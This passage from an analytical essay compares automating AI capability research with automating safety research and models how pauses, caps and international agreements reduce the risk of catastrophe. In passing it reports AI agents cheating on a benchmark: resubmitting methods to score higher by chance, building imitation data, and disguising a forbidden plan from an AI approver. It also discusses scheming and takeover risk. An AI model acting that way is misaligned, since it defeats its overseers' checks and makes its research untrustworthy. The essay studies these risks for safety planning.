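| Clear feedback | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Need for labour more than computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Low risk of sabotage by scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Weighted average | | 5.2 | 6.4 |

Capability research scores higher overall than safety research, but the two groups overlap. The software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks scores highest, at 7.4, and alignment theory scores lowest, at 4.0. AI control (5.8) and tests for dangerous capabilities (5.9) score above improvements to the first stage of model training (5.4), where computing power is the main constraint.

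One commenter disputed the score for scheming, in which an AI system pretends to cooperate while pursuing its own goals. Systems at around human level may not scheme at all, so the commenter wanted the forecast to treat the cases with and without scheming separately. The forecaster correctly replied that removing this factor would not change the conclusion. Capabilities would still lead by 6.3 to 5.4.

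The same commenter argued that capability research will lose its advantage in feedback. Once AI systems do well on tasks that take a week, testing an improvement on such tasks will take a week too, while many areas of safety research could still use tests that last minutes or hours. The commenter granted that this slowdown would not affect research on training efficiency or on the first stage of training, which has a quick and reliable measure.

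Clear feedback is the right factor to question, because without it the two sides are almost level, at 6.0 for capabilities and 5.9 for safety. But the objection alone cannot reverse the result, because capabilities would stay ahead by 0.2 points even if the three affected areas got the lowest possible score for feedback. A greater need for computing power could reverse it if that factor's weight were slightly more than doubled. The forecaster admits being quite uncertain about the weights and spending only about a week on the question.

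Another reader suggested an eighth factor, whether a field can use many mediocre results. Researchers on AI control can learn from thousands of simulated attacks, even clumsy ones, while thousands of mediocre ideas for training a model are worth little. The forecaster agreed but did not add the factor. The model also leaves out how well the work divides among many AI systems and whether the people who check it become a bottleneck. These omissions limit the model's usefulness for estimating speed more than for estimating the order.

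Forecasts of how much AI will speed up research vary widely, and those the forecaster found do not separate safety from capabilities. In a survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave a 20 percent chance that AI research would go three times faster by 2029, while people with strong forecasting records gave 8 percent. Forethought gave about a 60 percent chance that, after full automation, more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year.

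People can also influence the order. Companies could let safety researchers use each new model for a month before anyone uses it for capability research. Safety researchers could define clear scores for more of their problems, since the lack of such scores is their largest disadvantage according to the forecast. But a score is useful only if it measures the right thing, and an AI agent will search hard for ways to raise it without solving the problem.

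### Errors that nobody notices

AI systems could produce a lot of safety research that is wrong in ways nobody detects. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from sabotage and from an open failure to find a solution. Even if neither happens, the research could look convincing but contain a critical mistake, leading developers to launch an unsafe system that they believe is safe.

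They expect such mistakes because alignment includes important tasks that have no precise definition of success, and many of these are hard for people to supervise. Benchmarks avoid part of this problem, so Chen and colleagues consider their own setting comparatively safe to automate. Even there, a monitor confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In others, it built training data to imitate the benchmark, or disguised a forbidden plan from the AI system that had to approve it. Chen and colleagues did not report a method from any of these attempts as a success.

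The monitor detected much of this because the agents wrote down what they were doing in their reasoning, which Anthropic warns future models might not do. The agents in this experiment were also not trying hard to avoid detection.

Honest mistakes can be harder to catch than cheating, especially if the checkers share blind spots. If 10 percent of AI research results contained a serious error and each independent check caught half of the remaining errors, five checks would leave about 0.3 percent of the results wrong. But if no checker could recognise half of the original errors, at least 5 percent of the results would stay wrong however many checks were done. Checks by several copies of one AI model, or by several models trained on similar data, may be much closer to the second case.

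The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues gives some hope for AI reviewers, because they noticed many of the same faults as the human experts. However, the AI reviewers gave serious faults and minor complaints similar weight. Both papers were also bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well, and the experiment could not show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good paper.

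Undetected errors limit how far research can lower the risk. Suppose Binder's planner launches when the estimated risk is 1 percent, but there is a 5 percent chance that the central safety argument contains a hidden flaw. If it does, half of all launches would end in catastrophe. The true risk is then about 3.5 percent. More AI research of the same kind could lower the estimate to zero, but the true risk would still be 2.5 percent. To lower it further, researchers need a check that does not rest on the same assumptions, such as an experiment whose outcome would be different if the argument were wrong.

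## What a delay buys under each view

If the field keeps hiring and its AI tools keep improving, the yearly risk-reduction rate r could rise for many years. Binder's launch rule, R* = m/(m + r), assumes that r is constant. With a rising r, the rule can favour launching today when waiting ten years would be safer.

### When the rate changes during the wait

Suppose the transition risk is 2 percent, the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year and r is 4 percent a year. Under the rule, any risk up to 0.001/(0.001 + 0.04), or 2.4 percent, is acceptable. The best date is therefore today if r stays at 4 percent, but not if r grows by 20 percent a year.

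| Years of waiting | Chance of success if r stays at 4% | Chance of success if r grows 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.00% | 98.00% |
| 1 | 97.98% | 97.99% |
| 5 | 97.87% | 98.07% |
| 10 | 97.68% | 98.37% |
| 13 | 97.53% | 98.47% |
| 20 | 97.14% | 98.02% |

At first, safety work adds 0.080 percentage points a year to the chance of success, and the background hazard removes 0.098. If r grows, the yearly gain equals the yearly loss after a year and a half. The chance of success returns to 98.0 percent after three years, and the best delay is about 13 years.

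With a constant r, gain and loss are equal only once, at the best date. In this example they are equal twice, first at 1.5 years, when the chance of success is at a low point, and again at the best date. The gain relative to the chance of success, rR/(1 − R), rises as long as r grows faster than r/(1 − R). Here r grows at a continuous rate of 18 percent a year, and r/(1 − R) starts at only 4.1 percent. To find the best date, a planner therefore has to compare the chance of success across the whole path:

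P(t) = e^(−mt) [1 − R₀ exp(−∫₀ᵗ r(u) du)]

A falling r also changes the best length of delay. Suppose hiring stops in the example of the 600 researchers, with a 50 percent risk, r starting at 9.5 percent and a stock exponent of 0.5. With a hazard of 2.5 percent a year, the best wait is five and a half years, compared with about nine if r stayed constant, and the risk at launch is 35 percent instead of 21. With a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the best wait increases from 41 years to about 70. Each year removes less risk than it would at a constant r, but so much risk remains that even slow progress is worth the small hazard.

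### Three kinds of pause

A pause can change r, depending on what happens to safety researchers and their tools. In one kind of pause, the field keeps growing and getting better AI tools. In another, funding and interest fade because the danger seems less urgent. A third kind also freezes the AI available for research.

The table shows the risk after each kind of five-year pause. The risk starts at 50 percent and r at 9.5 percent. On the elapsed-time view, r stays constant. On the effort view, it rises and falls with the number of researchers, and on the capable-AI view, it rises and falls with the AI multiplier.

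| During the pause | Elapsed time | Accumulated effort | Capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff grow 21% a year; AI multiplier doubles every two years | 31% | 23% | 14% |
| Staff shrink 20% a year; AI multiplier doubles every two years | 31% | 38% | 14% |
| Staff grow 21% a year; AI multiplier stays fixed | 31% | 23% | 31% |

Fading support does the most damage under the effort view. If staff numbers shrink by 20 percent a year forever, all future work totals less than 2,700 researcher-years, and the risk never falls below 33 percent, however long the pause lasts. With a hazard of 2.5 percent a year, the pause stops being worthwhile after about four years. Diminishing returns would make the results worse. With a stock exponent of 0.5, the risk after five years is 31 percent in a growing field and 40 percent in a shrinking one.

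On the elapsed-time view, a shrinking field still makes full progress, but only if the right people keep their jobs. About 200 of the 600 would remain after five years. If the cuts ended a project that one person had pursued for a decade, someone else might have to start it over.

Frozen tools would reduce the benefit of a delay most under the capable-AI view. The 31 percent risk in the table may be too low, because it is based on the assumption that today's systems can support today's rate of progress for another five years. At 5 percent a year, the lower of the two rates Bostrom assumes before AGI, the risk would still be 39 percent.

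Staff and AI may also multiply each other's effect. If they do, the three pauses would leave risks of about 4, 26 and 23 percent, so a pause that stopped growth in either staff or AI would lose more than 40 percent of the benefit.

Nobody has seen how a pause lasting years would affect funding, so the shrinking field is hypothetical. Donors might lose interest if no alarming new systems appeared, or they might give more if a pause convinced them that governments took the danger seriously. The rules of the pause could also secure some support for the field. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to devote a minimum share of their computing power to safety research, which they could do by donating it to outside nonprofits. The minimum would start at about 5 percent, low enough to be harmless even if companies effectively used all of it for capabilities, and would rise once the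 rule worked.

The group's simplest proposal is a temporary pause in which companies use all their computing power to serve customers. The pause is relatively easy to enforce, because inspectors don't have to distinguish safety research from capability research. But it leaves company safety teams with no computing power for experiments and no better models to study. The group considers it a stopgap and would reserve a minimum amount of computing power for safety research if inspectors could enforce that.

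### A pause that also stops protection

Stopping all technological progress could do harm even on the elapsed-time view, if it also stopped the work that makes people safer. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) begins with a model where the danger in any year depends only on the level of technology. Society has to pass through each level once, so moving faster reduces the time spent at dangerous levels. In this model, speeding up cannot raise the total risk, and stopping permanently makes a catastrophe inevitable, because any constant yearly risk eventually leads to one.

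The conclusion changes if protection improves with time alone. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's counterexample, the yearly hazard is the level of technology divided by (1 + t)², where t is the number of years from now. If technology grows as (1 + t)^k, with k below 1, the hazard adds up to 1/(1 − k) over all future years. At k = 0.5 the total is 2, which gives a 14 percent chance of surviving forever. Holding technology at its present level (k = 0) raises that chance to 37 percent. If k is 1 or more, the chance is zero.

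This is a formal version of the elapsed-time view, in which slower progress helps because protective work continues at its old speed while the dangerous technology slows down. If a pause delayed both equally, society would face the same dangers later with no better protection, and would be exposed to present dangers for longer.

### How a pause works in Gan's model

Li Gan's 2026 working papers give the most complete numerical analysis of how a pause affects safety research. Their 18-month run-up starts with AI that fully automates software engineering. At full speed, a company uses 50 percent of its computing power for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers.

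Let s be the share of computing power that goes to safety research. Learning at the usual share counts as 1, and half of it needs no dedicated computing power:

learning speed = 0.5 + 0.5 √(s/0.05)

A pause frees the half of the computing power that normally goes to capability research, and Gan compares several uses for it. The last column of the table shows the fraction of later hazard that remains after 12 months.

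| Use of computing power in the pause | Safety share | Learning speed | Later hazard remaining after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it serves customers | 0% | 0.5 | 60% |
| Safety keeps its usual share | 5% | 1 | 36% |
| Capability share moves to safety | 55% | 2.16 | 11% |
| All of it goes to safety | 100% | 2.74 | 6% |

Using twenty times as much computing power for safety research makes learning only 2.74 times as fast, but the difference over a year is large because the reductions in the hazard compound. The hazard halves about every eight months when safety research gets its usual share of computing power, and every 2.9 months when it gets all of it.

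Gan notes that a fixed safety share gives a constant rate of learning, even though the company's computing power doubles every six months. Binder's and Bostrom's models also have a constant rate, but a much lower one. Gan's main results are therefore closest to the elapsed-time view, although the papers are about how to use computing power.

The effort view is closer to a variant in which half of learning uses computing power, and the speed of that half grows with the square root of the amount used. At the usual share, that half doubles in speed every year, so overall learning is 1.5 times as fast after 12 months and 1.9 times as fast after 18.

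### Where the learning rate comes from

Gan's rate of learning is based on a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The group imagines outside assessors who put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75 percent if companies go at full speed. If the government used the assessors' estimates to cap each company's risk, the chance would fall to about 40 percent. The group says it is highly uncertain about how fast AI will advance and how hard alignment is, and offers these numbers only "for the sake of example".

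Gan represents the cap as a 12-month pause at the start of the run-up, with safety research at its usual share and computing power standing still. A 75 percent probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, since 1 − e^(−1.386) = 0.75. The pause multiplies this later hazard by 0.356 and adds 0.018 for the danger from existing systems during the wait:

1.386 × 0.356 + 0.018 = 0.511

A cumulative hazard of 0.511 gives a 40 percent probability. Gan chose the learning rate that makes this equation hold, so the result is not evidence that a year of research would cut the risk that much.

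The fit also attributes the whole reduction in hazard to research. But in the AI Futures Project's proposal, the cap would also encourage companies to use safer but less efficient designs, monitor their systems closely and withdraw any that misbehaved. If these measures produced half of the proportional fall in hazard, the learning rate would be about half of Gan's.

A pause looks very different at lower rates. The next table recalculates the same 12-month pause, keeping the full-speed risk at 75 percent.

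| Rate of safety learning | Risk after the pause |
|---|---|
| Gan's fitted rate | 40% |
| Half of it | 57% |
| A quarter of it | 67% |
| 9.5 percent a year, as in the 600-researcher example | 72% |
| No learning | 76% |

Gan also considers a case where the risk is 25 percent at full speed and 10 percent with the pause. This tests how much the results depend on the starting risk, but it provides no evidence about the learning rate, because Gan chose the 10 percent to keep the proportional fall in hazard the same.

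### After the pause

The fit assumes that computing power stays constant during the pause, but the rest of the analysis assumes it keeps growing. After a 12-month pause, a company has four times as much computing power as when it stopped. If it then devotes its usual share of that power to capability research, it gets through the remaining steps faster, so a pause at the start of the run-up delays its end by only 5.2 months.

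This severely limits the benefit of a pause that serves only customers. Over 12 months at half speed, the company misses six months' worth of safety learning. Finishing 5.2 months later doesn't quite make up for that, so the company reaches the most dangerous systems knowing slightly less than if it had never paused. Starting the same pause in month 10 delays the end by about 8.5 months, which leaves a small net gain in safety learning.

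Gan calculates the risk after a 12-month pause under several assumptions about safety learning. Each pause starts at its best date, and the full-speed risk is always 75 percent.

| How safety learning works | Risk if the freed computing power goes to safety | Risk if all computing power serves customers |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate at a given share | 20% | 63% |
| Rate also grows with the amount of computing power | 7% | 58% |
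| Rate triples as AI becomes more capable | 20% | 62% |
| Constant rate, a quarter as high | 54% | 69% |

The first three rows roughly correspond to the elapsed-time, effort and capable-AI views. Within either column, they differ by at most 13 percentage points, while moving the freed computing power from customers to safety changes the result by at least 42 points. The choice of view matters less here than in the five-year example because the run-up is short and Gan's learning rate is so high that one year removes most of the hazard. At a quarter of that rate, the best use of the pause still leaves a risk above 50 percent.

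Limiting what the company does after the pause would also help. If the company starts a year late, it can follow its original schedule with one eighth of its computing power instead of one half. With that limit, pausing at the start and moving the freed computing power to safety leaves a risk of 15 percent.

### When to pause

Earlier months are generally worth more in Gan's model, because knowledge gained early protects against everything that follows. That conflicts with the AI Futures Project's claim that extra time is most valuable late, when smarter AI systems can help with alignment. In Gan's model, a 12-month pause with extra safety research works best at the start of the run-up, even if the learning rate triples over that period.

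The best date to start a pause moves much later only if stronger AI speeds up learning and early findings also lose value. If half of the knowledge doesn't carry over to the final systems and learning becomes three times as fast, the best pause starts at month 9.2 and leaves a 27 percent risk, compared with 30 percent for a pause at the start. If findings lose half their value but learning doesn't speed up, the best pause starts at month 2.1 and is barely better than one that starts immediately. People who want to save a pause for later therefore need to believe both that future AI will be a much better research tool and that much of today's safety research will soon be out of date.

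Waiting longer also brings more danger. Gan separates the hazard of running a system for a month from the hazard of building a stronger one, and a pause stops only the hazard of building. By month 16, ordinary safety research no longer reduces later hazard by enough to justify another month of running the existing system.

If safety research achieves nothing, some slowdowns do harm. Minimum shares for customers and safety research, set to delay the end by a year, raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 points, because the company spends longer with each dangerous system. A rule that makes companies do AI research with older models raises it by 16.8 points, since most of the extra time comes late. A 12-month pause at the start lowers it by 4.7 points, because the company later passes through the dangerous levels faster. This benefit depends on faster progress not making each new step more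 dangerous, an assumption many people would reject.

### Caps, races and agreements

Under a cap on monthly risk, the length of the delay depends on how productive safety research is. Gan sets a cap that delays development by 12 months at the fitted learning rate. The delay grows to 25 months at half that rate and 52 months at a quarter of it. At a quarter of the rate, the total probability of catastrophe also rises from 75 to 95 percent, because a small monthly risk adds up over so many months. A government that sets a cap without knowing the learning rate could therefore face a much longer delay and a higher total risk than it expected.

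To meet the hazard cap, the company has to cut the final system's hazard by a factor of about 57. At the fitted rate, this takes at least 17.2 months, even with all computing power in safety research. If a rival would catch up after a 12-month delay, the company has 30 months in total. If learning is slower than 57 percent of the fitted rate, no plan can meet both the hazard cap and the 30-month deadline.

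In Gan's model of a race between three companies, extra time also lowers risk more than extra safety effort does. The companies initially finish the run-up in 18 months with a 75 percent risk. Requiring each company to use 25 percent of its computing power for safety, five times the usual share, lowers the risk to 54 percent. A common limit on capability research, chosen to serve the companies' joint interest, lengthens the run-up to 69 months and lowers the risk to 4 percent. The difference is this large because using five times the share of computing power for safety speeds up learning only 1.6-fold, while the longer run-up provides 3.8 times as many months. It would be smaller if computing power had weaker diminishing returns.

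Countries might not be able to keep a pause going for that long. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that stop advancing AI while their computing power keeps growing. The longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that secretly resumed could catch up with the frozen frontier, so each has to pay for closer monitoring of the other. In the paper's example, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but fewer than six after two years. The agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs after 18.9 months.

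Gan finds that if both countries also do verified safety research, the agreement can last 25.5 months, because cooperation becomes more valuable and cheating less tempting. Safety work during a pause can therefore make each month more productive and the pause longer. These estimates depend on assumed monitoring costs and on how much each country values winning, so they illustrate the mechanism more than they predict how long a real agreement would last.

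### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Delay also affects how people discover dangers. Suppose 5,000 patients are taking a new drug in a trial. If the drug causes harm only after ten years, doctors can discover this by waiting, and selling it to millions would just expose more people. But if it harms one patient in a million, the trial will probably never reveal the problem, and only wider use will.

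Economists have modelled both kinds of learning, and Gan compares their results. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, society learns about a technology's risks as time passes, which leads to gradual adoption. In *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2025), by Joshua Gans, society learns by adopting the technology, which generally favours faster adoption. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), by Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, allows for both kinds of learning and derives a limit on the speed of adoption that adapts over time. According to Gan, this limit gives the best worst-case guarantee when a regulator doesn't know how society learns about the dangers.

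A pause on new models can allow both kinds of learning about existing ones, as long as people keep using them. It provides knowledge about stronger systems only where those findings carry over. If the most important harms appear only once stronger systems are in use, people may learn little from even a long pause. However, learning by use is reasonable only if people can still learn from the first serious failure after it happens.

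Gan's own formula is hard to place in either group. It holds constant the half of learning that may come from deployed models, even when the company puts everything into safety research and serves no customers. If that half fell to zero when the company stopped serving customers, learning would be 2.2 times as fast as usual, not 2.74.

If all computing power instead serves customers, their share rises from 45 to 100 percent, but the formula leaves out what people might learn from the extra use. If the half of learning that comes from use grew with the square root of use, its contribution would rise from 0.5 to about 0.75. Putting all computing power into safety would then produce three times as much learning as serving only customers, instead of five and a half times.
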